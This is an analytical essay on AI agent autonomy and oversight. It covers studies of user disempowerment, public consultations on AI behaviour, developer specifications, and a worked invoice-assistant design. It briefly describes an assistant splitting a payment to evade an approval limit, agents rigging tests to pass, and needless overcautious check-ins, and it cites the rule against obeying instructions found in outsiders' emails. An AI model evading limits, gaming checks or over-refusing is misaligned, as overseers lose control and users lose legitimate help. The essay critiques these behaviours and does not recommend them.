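The largest study of this kind of regret with AI covers conversations rather than agents. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to an AI is disempowering by this definition only if it leads to one of those results.

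Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mostly measures the *potential* for such harm. Claude models sorted the conversations, and more than 95 percent of their ratings came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The main results were:

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
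| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

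The clearest regret came from people who had let Claude write for them. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many came back upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people had asked for Claude's help and chosen to send the messages, so both their instructions and their behavior had seemed to favor delegation.

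Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief.

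So the ratings turned negative when people noticed that something had gone wrong, and many never noticed. A developer that trained on the early ratings would reward some conversations that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often answers were disempowering, so the scoring neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

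The regret figures are probably too low, because the study examined each conversation separately and most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because people regret messages they wrote themselves too, and someone whose partner has just left may blame the chatbot that helped with the wording. The ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

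They suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. A week after drafting a difficult message, Claude could ask whether the person sent it, whether it sounded like them and whether they would want the same help again. Asking people who wrote their own messages the same questions would provide the missing comparison. Check-ins would help much less with users who had come to believe something false, since most of them still believed it and one thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Asking them again would only record the same belief, so somebody has to check the facts first.

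## Gathering collective input on how AI should behave

The bookkeeper can choose an approval setting for herself, but a developer that trains one model for millions of people has to decide how it behaves before any of them can change a setting. That decision also affects people who never use the product. Since 2023, several developers have consulted groups of ordinary people on such decisions. Some groups voted on rules, some ranked a model's answers, and some discussed AI agents with one another. These methods yield different kinds of preference, and none of them has yet given the public much power over a product.

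### Voting on a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that gathers public input on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick principles for a chatbot. Anthropic was training Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and those picks then steer the training. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes what happened when members of the public supplied them instead.

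Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied 21 example statements to start. The 1,002 participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything it judged irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot had no way to report anything. An agent with an email account can send reports, so that statement would be well worth voting on today.

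Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. To find statements that both groups accepted, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. They kept statements that scored above about 0.72, a cutoff that gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

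Suppose 90 percent of participants belong to group A and all of them agree with a statement, while 70 percent of the much smaller group B agree. Overall, 97 percent of people agree, but the score is 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70, so the statement fails. This scoring method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes the subjects on which people most need a decision. For example, a statement putting the common good above individual rights failed, as did one putting individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution includes neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

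They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the other model declined to answer, while the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. But no test measured how closely either model followed its principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, also says it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same set of prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

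Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The votes behind it were stated preferences, and people cast them on one statement at a time, without discussion.

### Ranking answers for the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process in which participants judged particular answers and the company inferred rules from their judgments.

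1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.
2. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their own preference and explained the ranking.
3. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time.
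4. OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes. In one version of this step, a model wrote the proposals and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher wrote them after reading participants' responses, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them.
5. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

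The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. The model that applied the Spec was also trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of its agreement with people may therefore have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

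Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed a decision on it.

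OpenAI says that participants judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that it never showed them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. These are serious gaps. Someone who ranks a persuasive political message first may like the message without having said whether a chatbot should write a different one for every voter. In Sagoff's terms, OpenAI asked people what they liked as consumers and used the answers to write a rule for them as citizens.

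The same method would have another weakness if it were used to decide how agents should behave. Most people shown an invoice with a changed account number would probably rank "ask the user first" at the top. But they would be judging a single request, while a bookkeeper would get 200 invoices a month.

OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says these studies informed some changes to the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment.

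### Discussing agents before answering

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s and now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In November 2025 the lab used the method to ask the public about AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in this Industry-Wide Forum. On an online platform, 503 people from the United States and India received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*.

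Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people preferred this to an agent that inferred their culture from location or language.

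Neither summary gives the percentages before and after discussion, or those of a control group, which answers the same surveys at the same times but does not deliberate. If support for letting agents make payments rose from 40 to 52 percent among participants and from 40 to 47 percent in the control group, deliberation would explain only five of the 12 points. The rest might come from the news. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier forum on chatbots, which Stanford ran with Meta, had 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in control groups.

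Participants accepted riskier uses on the condition that somebody could stop a bad action, and an approval prompt meets that condition only if people read it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, so a developer should not take the result as support for approval prompts in general. A participant who had known about the testers might have asked for a different safeguard, such as a day's delay on large payments, or might have gone back to opposing the use.

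Neither summary names a product that changed. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader agenda.

### Asking people in many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations. It held six in 2025, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. The project developed the sixth round, about agents, with the Stanford forum. That round asked about trade-offs because the level of oversight "does trade off with effort", as the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* puts it.

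More than a thousand people took part in that round. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, even if this made them slower. This question is better than those in most of the polls described earlier because it includes a drawback, but it doesn't specify how much slower the agents would be or how many mistakes asking would prevent.

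Participants also wanted remedies when AI made mistakes. Of those who used AI daily at work, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when it made an error, and three-quarters thought automatic refunds for its financial mistakes were very important. A company can offer both without approval prompts, so a designer should not treat a request for either as a request to approve the AI's actions.

Almost none of the people who gave these answers had let an AI handle money, so they had little experience of what they were judging. However, most used AI every day, a much larger share than in the later Rutgers survey of Americans. The two populations differ, but the dialogue probably attracted more AI users than a random sample would have included.

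Small changes in a question's wording may also greatly affect the answers. In the agents round, 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The project's review of the year reports 58 percent for *local* elected representatives. The added word, a different round or a different set of respondents could each explain the 20-point difference. Developers should not base anything on either number until the cause is known.

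### AI agents that stand in for people

Real discussion is expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that even well-funded deliberative polls reach at most a few hundred people. One proposed solution is to have an AI agent interview each person and then argue on their behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each person helped divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

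Everyone tried three processes in random order. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself. On average, people rated the processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, in that order, on a ten-point scale.

Anthis and colleagues report that the stand-ins closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire people filled in after each process. Going by the paper's effect sizes, the stand-ins closed 58 percent of the gap when people compared the three processes directly, and 40 percent in ratings given along the way. The result for fairness is stronger, since people rated the process with stand-ins nearly as fair as taking part themselves, and the remaining difference could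 be due to chance.

Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people may prefer validation to challenge, and that preferences improve only when people work to understand one another. They would use AI to summarize, translate and moderate, and leave the arguing to humans. In the experiment, people's own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after a stand-in had argued for them. The similar figures are weak evidence that little reflection is lost with a stand-in, because people who answer a budget question twice will give somewhat different answers anyway, and the study had no group that did only that. The figures also don't show whether people moved for good reasons.

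Stand-ins also create a new way to gain influence. In 5,947 discussions among agents that represented invented people, an agent moved the budget further toward its person's wishes when that person had told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Of the human participants, 80 percent were at least moderately worried about such manipulation, and one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". An organizer could fix message length and give everyone the same model, but it would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to cooperate less.

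Simulating a panel from demographic records is less promising than using agents like these, which had interviewed the people they represented. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) re-created a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using 498 agents, each built from a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone. A developer that used such a panel to choose its defaults would mostly learn its own model's predictions of what people think.

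| Process | Whom it asked | What they did | Kind of preference | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Voted on short rules and wrote new ones | Stated, one rule at a time | One research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Ranked four answers per prompt and gave reasons | Choices between answers, from which OpenAI inferred rules | A clarification about political content, among other updates |
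| Industry-Wide Forum | 503 people in the United States and India | Learned about agents, questioned experts and talked | Stated after discussion | No product change announced in the summaries |
| Global Dialogues on agents | Over 1,000 people in several world regions | Answered questions about agents | Stated, with slower performance as a cost | Informed the Stanford forum |
| AI stand-ins | 746 Americans | Divided budgets in person and through an AI | Stated, then interpreted by an AI | Nothing; it was an experiment |

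### Whether discussion produces reflective preferences

Organizers often say these processes do more than a poll can. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Global Dialogues bring out "considered judgments", and Enríquez and colleagues write that people in deliberative forums change their views through genuine reflection rather than pressure to conform. If these claims are right, the results would come close to reflective endorsement.

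The evidence on whether social pressure sways people in group discussions is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that after people voiced support for a position in discussion, the group's opinion tended to move toward it. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons, as we would expect if listeners were weighing them. But it was no stronger when the arguments were new. If people were mainly learning new information, new arguments should have moved them more than familiar ones. Some may instead have followed whichever side sounded more confident or had more speakers.

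Deliberative polls are good at giving participants facts and alternatives but worse at conveying consequences, which participants hear about but don't experience. An expert can tell a participant that checking a payment takes a minute, but she can't learn from this that by the fiftieth request she will approve without reading. This matters less for decisions about parole or loans, since the participants will rarely supervise the system themselves. When the system is an assistant that acts on their own behalf, they miss much of what they need to know.

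The Forum's summaries also don't report whether people held the same views months later. Until organizers check, it is safer to call the results informed stated preferences.

### Objections to who decides

A consultation can also fail because of decisions made before or after the participants speak, such as whom to include. The Anthropic project turned away people who had not recently talked or read about generative AI, although its rules were meant to represent the American public. The organizers say that in pilots without this filter, confused participants submitted statements unrelated to AI. That is a better reason to explain the subject than to exclude people, and Huang and colleagues recommend more education for communities with little experience of AI.

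Deliberation takes longer than voting, so people also drop out. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that in an earlier Indian deliberative poll on AI, 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. Those who stay may be more interested in the subject or have more free time. The Industry-Wide Forum had 503 participants. If half came from each country, even a perfect random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points for each country.

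Sponsors also frame the question. Meta lists the Forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users find them most valuable. Both assume that companies will build agents. Academics and civil society groups checked the Forum's briefing materials for balance, which guards against slanted facts but doesn't add the question of whether companies should release agents yet. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly on that larger issue, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would let the assembly choose its own questions, but its answers would take effect only if companies and governments agreed to act on them.

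When groups disagree, organizers have mostly kept the preferences people share. OpenAI, too, worked from preferences common across its participants and left disagreements for later research. This approach favors vague rules. Nearly everybody can accept "AI should be respectful", but people may object to a rule that an agent must ask before paying more than $500. If organizers leave that rule out, the developer decides whether the agent asks. Letting each user change the setting is a good solution for defaults. OpenAI mentions a similar idea, offering several sets of defaults that reflect different perspectives. User choice fails for rules that protect other people, because a safeguard doesn't protect a supplier if the bookkeeper can switch it off.

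None of these processes compared what participants said with how they used an agent. Usage data would add little on whether people want a safeguard, because the organizers were asking about rules for everybody, and a person's habits reveal little about the rules she would want for others. But it would help show whether the safeguard works, which depends on what people do when the prompt appears.

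The most basic objection is that the company keeps the final say. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, but they can ignore the advice they receive. OpenAI says that it is less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. In Democracy Technologies' report on Meta's forums, a speaker says "the commitment is very real" when discussing bringing democratic input into the company's systems, but describes this as something the company is still working out.

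OpenAI's defense of its refusals is stronger than a general promise. A participant who ranks one political message can't see the effect of a million tailored ones, and the people whom those messages would manipulate had no special voice in the process. But by the same argument, OpenAI should next tell participants about the risk and ask again. If they still wanted tailored messages, it could publish its reasons for overruling them. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need more deliberation. It has released its data, so outsiders can at least check whether its proposals match what people said.

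The Collective Intelligence Project replies to critics of such partnerships that companies are already releasing agents and making these choices by default. A consultation that a company can overrule is still better than none, provided the company doesn't describe the result as the public's decision.

### A proposal: deliberation with participants' own records

The design proposed here would combine a deliberative poll with records of how the participants use an agent, so that they can discuss consequences they have experienced.

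1. An outside organization recruits 1,200 users of the invoice assistant. Each spends a month with approvals on and a month with them off, in random order. The organization plants harmless errors in both months, having told everyone that it will.
2. It randomly divides the users into four groups of 300. One group sees its own records and then discusses them, one sees its records without discussion, one holds a discussion without records, and one does neither. A record shows the time spent on approvals, the errors caught and the errors missed. Only the user sees her own record, and the discussion groups that use records see the totals for everyone.
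3. All four groups answer two separate questions: which setting they want for themselves, and which rule they would want for every firm.
4. A separate panel of suppliers and other people who don't use the assistant sees the totals and votes on rules that protect outsiders, such as those about changes to bank details.
5. Both panels vote on the final wording of any rule that the company draws from their answers.
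6. Six months later, the organization asks everyone again and checks which setting each user has chosen.

The four groups make it possible to separate what people learn from their records from what they learn from each other. Suppose the share of users who want approval before every payment comes out like this:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see own record | 70% | 66% |
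| Sees own record | 48% | 45% |

Seeing the record lowers support by more than 20 points, while discussion lowers it by three or four. With 300 people in each group, a difference of up to about eight points could easily be chance, so the company could not say that discussion had any effect. It would have learned that many users ask for approvals because they don't know how these work out in practice. If discussion had a large effect on answers about the rule for every firm and hardly any on answers about people's own settings, that would support Sagoff's distinction between citizens and consumers.

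The company should state in advance what it will do with the answers. It could promise either to adopt any rule that two-thirds of each panel supports or to explain publicly within 60 days why it refused. If it won't promise even an explanation, it should describe the exercise as market research.

The design also has weaknesses. People who agree to share their records may be unusual, as in Cheng, Lam and colleagues' study of chat histories. Announcing the planted errors will make users more alert. The company still produces the logs, so an auditor has to confirm that each record includes the wrong payments that nobody noticed.

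## Writing specifications and default settings

By the time the invoice company buys a model and chooses any defaults, the developer has already trained the model to ask in some situations and go ahead in others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document describing how their models should behave, so the company can check which defaults come with the model.

### What the developers have written

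*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to respect a user's right "to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then fix it that way. The document accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. The document also asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and it counts needless check-ins during simple tasks as a fault.

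These provisions can conflict when the bookkeeper turns off every approval. The setting is within her purview, but she might not endorse it on reflection. If Claude treats her setting like the bug, it should voice its concern and then do as she asked. However, Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. It should also stop when Anthropic tells it to, because stopping rarely does damage.

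OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) has more detailed rules for agents. The assistant and the user must share a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a list of what it will book, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right, so that one answer covers every booking.

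The assistant must stay within the agreed scope, even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest, and every scope must expire. Within that scope, the assistant should prefer steps that are easy to undo, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since this "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

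OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on August 18, and OpenAI then reorganized the document on October 29 around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

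Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The 2025 rules for agents are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its current wording. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. It covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*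 (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose the invoice assistant needs approval for payments above $1,000, a $1,200 invoice is due today, and the bookkeeper is on a plane. The assistant could get around the limit by paying two installments of $600. Under Microsoft's draft, it should leave the invoice unpaid and report the problem, and OpenAI's rule about scope leads to the same result. Anthropic gives similar advice for programming, where Claude should admit that it can't find a proper fix instead of rigging the tests to pass. Paying the supplier late is a drawback, but the limit wouldn't protect anyone if the assistant could evade it whenever it was inconvenient.

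### What each provision rests on

The developers do not sort their provisions by the kind of evidence behind them, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| Provision | Developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follow users' decisions about their own affairs | Anthropic | Stated preference: the user's instruction |
| Stay within the scope the user agreed to | OpenAI | Stated preference, given in advance |
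| Let context and user history override minor guidelines | OpenAI | Observed use, along with other clues |
| Don't ask for confirmation of trivial actions | OpenAI | Observed use: people who see too many prompts approve them automatically |
| Don't check in needlessly on simple tasks | Anthropic | An assumed preference: users find it annoying |
| Accept reliance that the person would endorse | Anthropic | Reflective endorsement, which the model has to guess |
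| Prefer actions that are easy to undo | OpenAI | Safety judgment |
| Avoid severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to cause it | Anthropic | Safety judgment |
| Stop when Anthropic says so | Anthropic | Safety judgment |
| Fail a task rather than work around the rules | Microsoft | Safety judgment |

None of these provisions comes with a survey result or a usage figure. The safety judgments don't need one. Askell and colleagues want Claude to accept human oversight because training is imperfect and could give a model harmful values that people need to find and correct. Large majorities tell pollsters they also want human control, but this reason would be just as good if every customer wanted a fully independent AI.

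The provisions about prompts and check-ins are different because they include claims about users that evidence can support or undermine. In Anthropic's own test, paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, which supports the claim about habituation. The claim that check-ins are annoying is less certain, because a bookkeeper who has just lost $300 would welcome a question that a programmer may find needless.

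OpenAI also relies on people's behavior when it explains why developers get broad latitude to set rules for their users. It trusts that a company whose rules are too restrictive will be "less competitive in an open market". But competition is better at removing annoying prompts than at keeping useful ones. Customers see every prompt, so they can switch to another assistant if theirs asks too much. When an assistant asks too little, they are much less able to respond, because they may not notice a wrong payment. If a supplier loses money instead, the supplier isn't the company's customer and can't take its business elsewhere.

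Anthropic and OpenAI both let the invoice company expand or restrict what its customers can change, within limits. The company therefore still makes most of the decision about invoices.

### Five questions for each action

The company should set the level of AI autonomy separately for each kind of action, because no single level suits both a draft email and a bank transfer. It can work through these questions in order:

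1. Who bears the loss if the action is wrong? If only the customer does, her informed choice should normally decide. If suppliers or other outsiders do, they need protection that she can't switch off.
2. Can someone undo the action, and everything that follows from it? If so, checking afterward may be enough. If not, the safeguard has to work before the action.
3. How many mistakes do people catch when the assistant asks them? If they catch few, the company needs a different safeguard, such as a delay or an automatic check.
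4. What do customers choose once they have seen the error rate, the time that checking takes and the catch rate? Their answers should set the default, and each customer should be able to depart from it wherever only she bears the loss.
5. Can the customer change her mind later? The harder a choice is to reverse, the better the evidence for it should be.

For the last of these, the company can follow Claude's constitution, in which Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock new behavior than of instructions to be more careful. The assistant could accept "ask me first" from anyone at the firm, but "stop asking" only from the person who controls the account.

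The answers for three of the assistant's actions might look like this:

| | Drafting an email | Paying a known supplier | Changing a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Nobody, until someone sends it | Mostly the customer | The supplier, the customer or both |
| Can someone undo it | Yes | Often, if the supplier refunds the money | The edit, yes; the payments that follow, often not |
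| How good is human checking | Good for tone, worse for facts | Moderate at first, then probably falling | Poor if the screen shows only the new number |
| What informed customers choose | Probably no approval | Varies with the value of their time | Suppliers need a say too |
| Can the choice change later | At once | At once | Only the company can relax the rule |
| Setting | Draft freely, ask before sending | Pay from a weekly list that the customer can edit | Always confirm with the supplier by phone |

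### Drafting an email

The assistant can write any number of drafts, because only the bookkeeper will see a bad one. Sending is a separate action that OpenAI lists among the side effects an assistant should minimize, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. If the company treated "handle email" as one permission, it would have to either require approval for every harmless draft or let the assistant email customers without approval.

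The bookkeeper will probably notice a rude sentence, but she may not check whether the attached statement belongs to the right customer. The software can check that by comparing the address with the name on the statement. After a few weeks, she might let the assistant send routine messages without asking, such as confirmations that an invoice has arrived. Emails that contain anyone's bank details should still need approval.

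### Paying a known supplier

When the supplier is genuine and the account number hasn't changed, the most likely mistakes are paying twice or paying the wrong amount. A supplier who wants more business will usually return the money.

In the customer question proposed earlier, which uses invented figures, a firm makes 160 such payments a month, each for $1,000 or less. About six go wrong each year, and checking every payment separately saves only about $40 per hour spent checking.

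A weekly list may be a better use of her time. It would contain about 37 payments. If she takes five minutes each week to read it and remove anything odd, she spends a little over four hours a year. If she catches two of the six wrong payments, she saves $600, or about $140 for each hour she spends. The company has to test this by planting errors in the list, because she may stop reading it just as she would stop reading prompts.

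The list also fits the behavior of programmers, who reject coding agents' plans far more often than single steps. A customer can still choose to approve every payment. But asking first can also harm other people, so the company should tell her that suppliers will wait for their money whenever she is away.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

The company has to judge an action by what it makes possible. Somebody can easily reverse a change to a supplier's account number by typing the old one back in, so a designer who considered only the edit would let the assistant make it without asking. But the next payment goes to the new account, and if a fraudster owns that account, the money may be gone before the real supplier complains.

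Requests for such changes also tend to arrive by email, and a fraudster can write a convincing one. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to obey instructions in documents or messages from outsiders. OpenAI says such text has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. That should stop the assistant from simply making the change, but the bookkeeper must still decide whether the email is genuine, and a prompt that displays the email gives her little evidence for judging that.

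Suppose one request in 50 is fraudulent and costs $8,000, and the bookkeeper's time is worth $60 an hour. These figures are also invented:

| Safeguard | Time per request | Fraud caught | Time plus expected loss, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | $0 + $160 = $160 |
| Approval on screen | 1 minute | 20% | $1 + $128 = $129 |
| Phone call to the number already on file | 10 minutes | 95% | $10 + $8 = $18 |

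The approval prompt helps a little, but the phone call is far better despite taking ten times as long. A firm that gets ten such requests a year would spend less than two hours on the calls. The call must go to the number already on file, because the number in the email may be the fraudster's.

The company should make this a fixed rule for all customers, because a bookkeeper who skips the calls also risks her supplier's income without the supplier's consent. The rule also makes it safer for the assistant to pay known suppliers from a list, since those payments depend on the account numbers on file being correct.

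### Rules in software and judgment in the model

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. By that standard, the rule about bank details belongs in the company's software, which can block the change until someone records the call. The company can leave the tone of an email to the model.

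They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule can have broad effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A developer that trained a model to ask before every payment could similarly end up with an assistant that asks before everything, whereas a rule in the software applies only where the company puts it.

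Another reason not to rely on the model here comes from *Coding agents are guessing* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark UnderSpecBench. The benchmark found that coding agents were no more restrained when the possible consequences were worse. Their willingness to ask for clarification also depended on whether the surrounding software gave them an explicit way to ask. The post recommends a fixed check outside the model that can block an action and tell the agent why. Newer models may do better, but such a check takes little effort to add and works even if they don't.

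### Three ways to supervise

A customer who has to approve every action knows that nothing happens without her consent, and neither the company nor the model has to guess which actions matter. This is sensible in the first week with a new assistant, when she is still learning what it does, or when the assistant acts only a few times a day. If it takes hundreds of actions a day, she will probably approve most of them without reading, so she will still spend time on approvals but get little protection from them.

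If the assistant asks only about consequential actions, the user sees fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one. The benchmark result is a reason not to let the assistant decide which actions are consequential, but a list written by the company will have gaps. The company can reduce the risk from those gaps by treating any unlisted action as consequential until someone has classified it.

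The third arrangement lets the assistant work until someone interrupts it. This takes the least effort from the customer, and many experienced programmers supervise coding agents this way. But it only works if she sees what the assistant is doing in time to stop it. She can interrupt an agent that spends an hour writing a report, but a payment goes through in a second. Delaying payments solves much of this problem. If the assistant sends her a list in the afternoon of the payments it will make the next morning, she has time to remove one.

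These arrangements can be combined. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, treats approval, default behavior and interruptibility as separate practices. For most customers of the invoice assistant, the best combination is probably a short list of actions that always need confirmation, a delay on routine payments and a stop button that works at any time. Customers who want to approve every payment should still be able to do so.

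### What the developer stands to gain

A company that charges per payment earns more when nothing holds payments up, and a developer that charges for the text its model generates earns more when agents run longer. Both therefore have a financial reason to conclude that customers want fewer interruptions.

Companies can also benefit from asking for approval too often. If the bookkeeper clicked "approve" on a payment to a fraudster, the company can say the mistake was hers. So a company that wants to avoid blame may value a prompt that catches almost nothing.

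The developers acknowledge some of this. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and they object to overcautious behavior, including needless check-ins, partly because it reflects poorly on Anthropic. OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. The 2025 Model Spec also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. These commitments cover the model's behavior, but they don't stop a manager at the invoice company from choosing whichever default earns more.

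One way to test the company's motives is to ask whether it would choose the same default if it had to pay for the mistakes. In the earlier example, a customer who is never asked loses about $3,600 a year. The company could offer to cover those losses for a fee. If the fee would have to be more than the saved time is worth to most customers, the company should not recommend the setting to them. Full cover might make customers careless, so they could bear part of each loss.

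### Signs of a bad setting

Even a well-chosen setting can stop working as customers get used to it or the model changes. Four signs should prompt a review, although each can have a harmless explanation:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People catch few bad actions | The planted errors were ones they didn't mind | Ask afterward whether they would have wanted to stop the action |
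| Customers regret what the assistant did | They are upset about one unlucky loss | Ask again a month later, and ask customers who lost nothing |
| Nobody changes the default | It suits nearly everyone | Make some new customers choose a setting before they start |
| Outsiders complain | The firm, not the assistant, made the mistake | Trace each complaint to the action that caused it |

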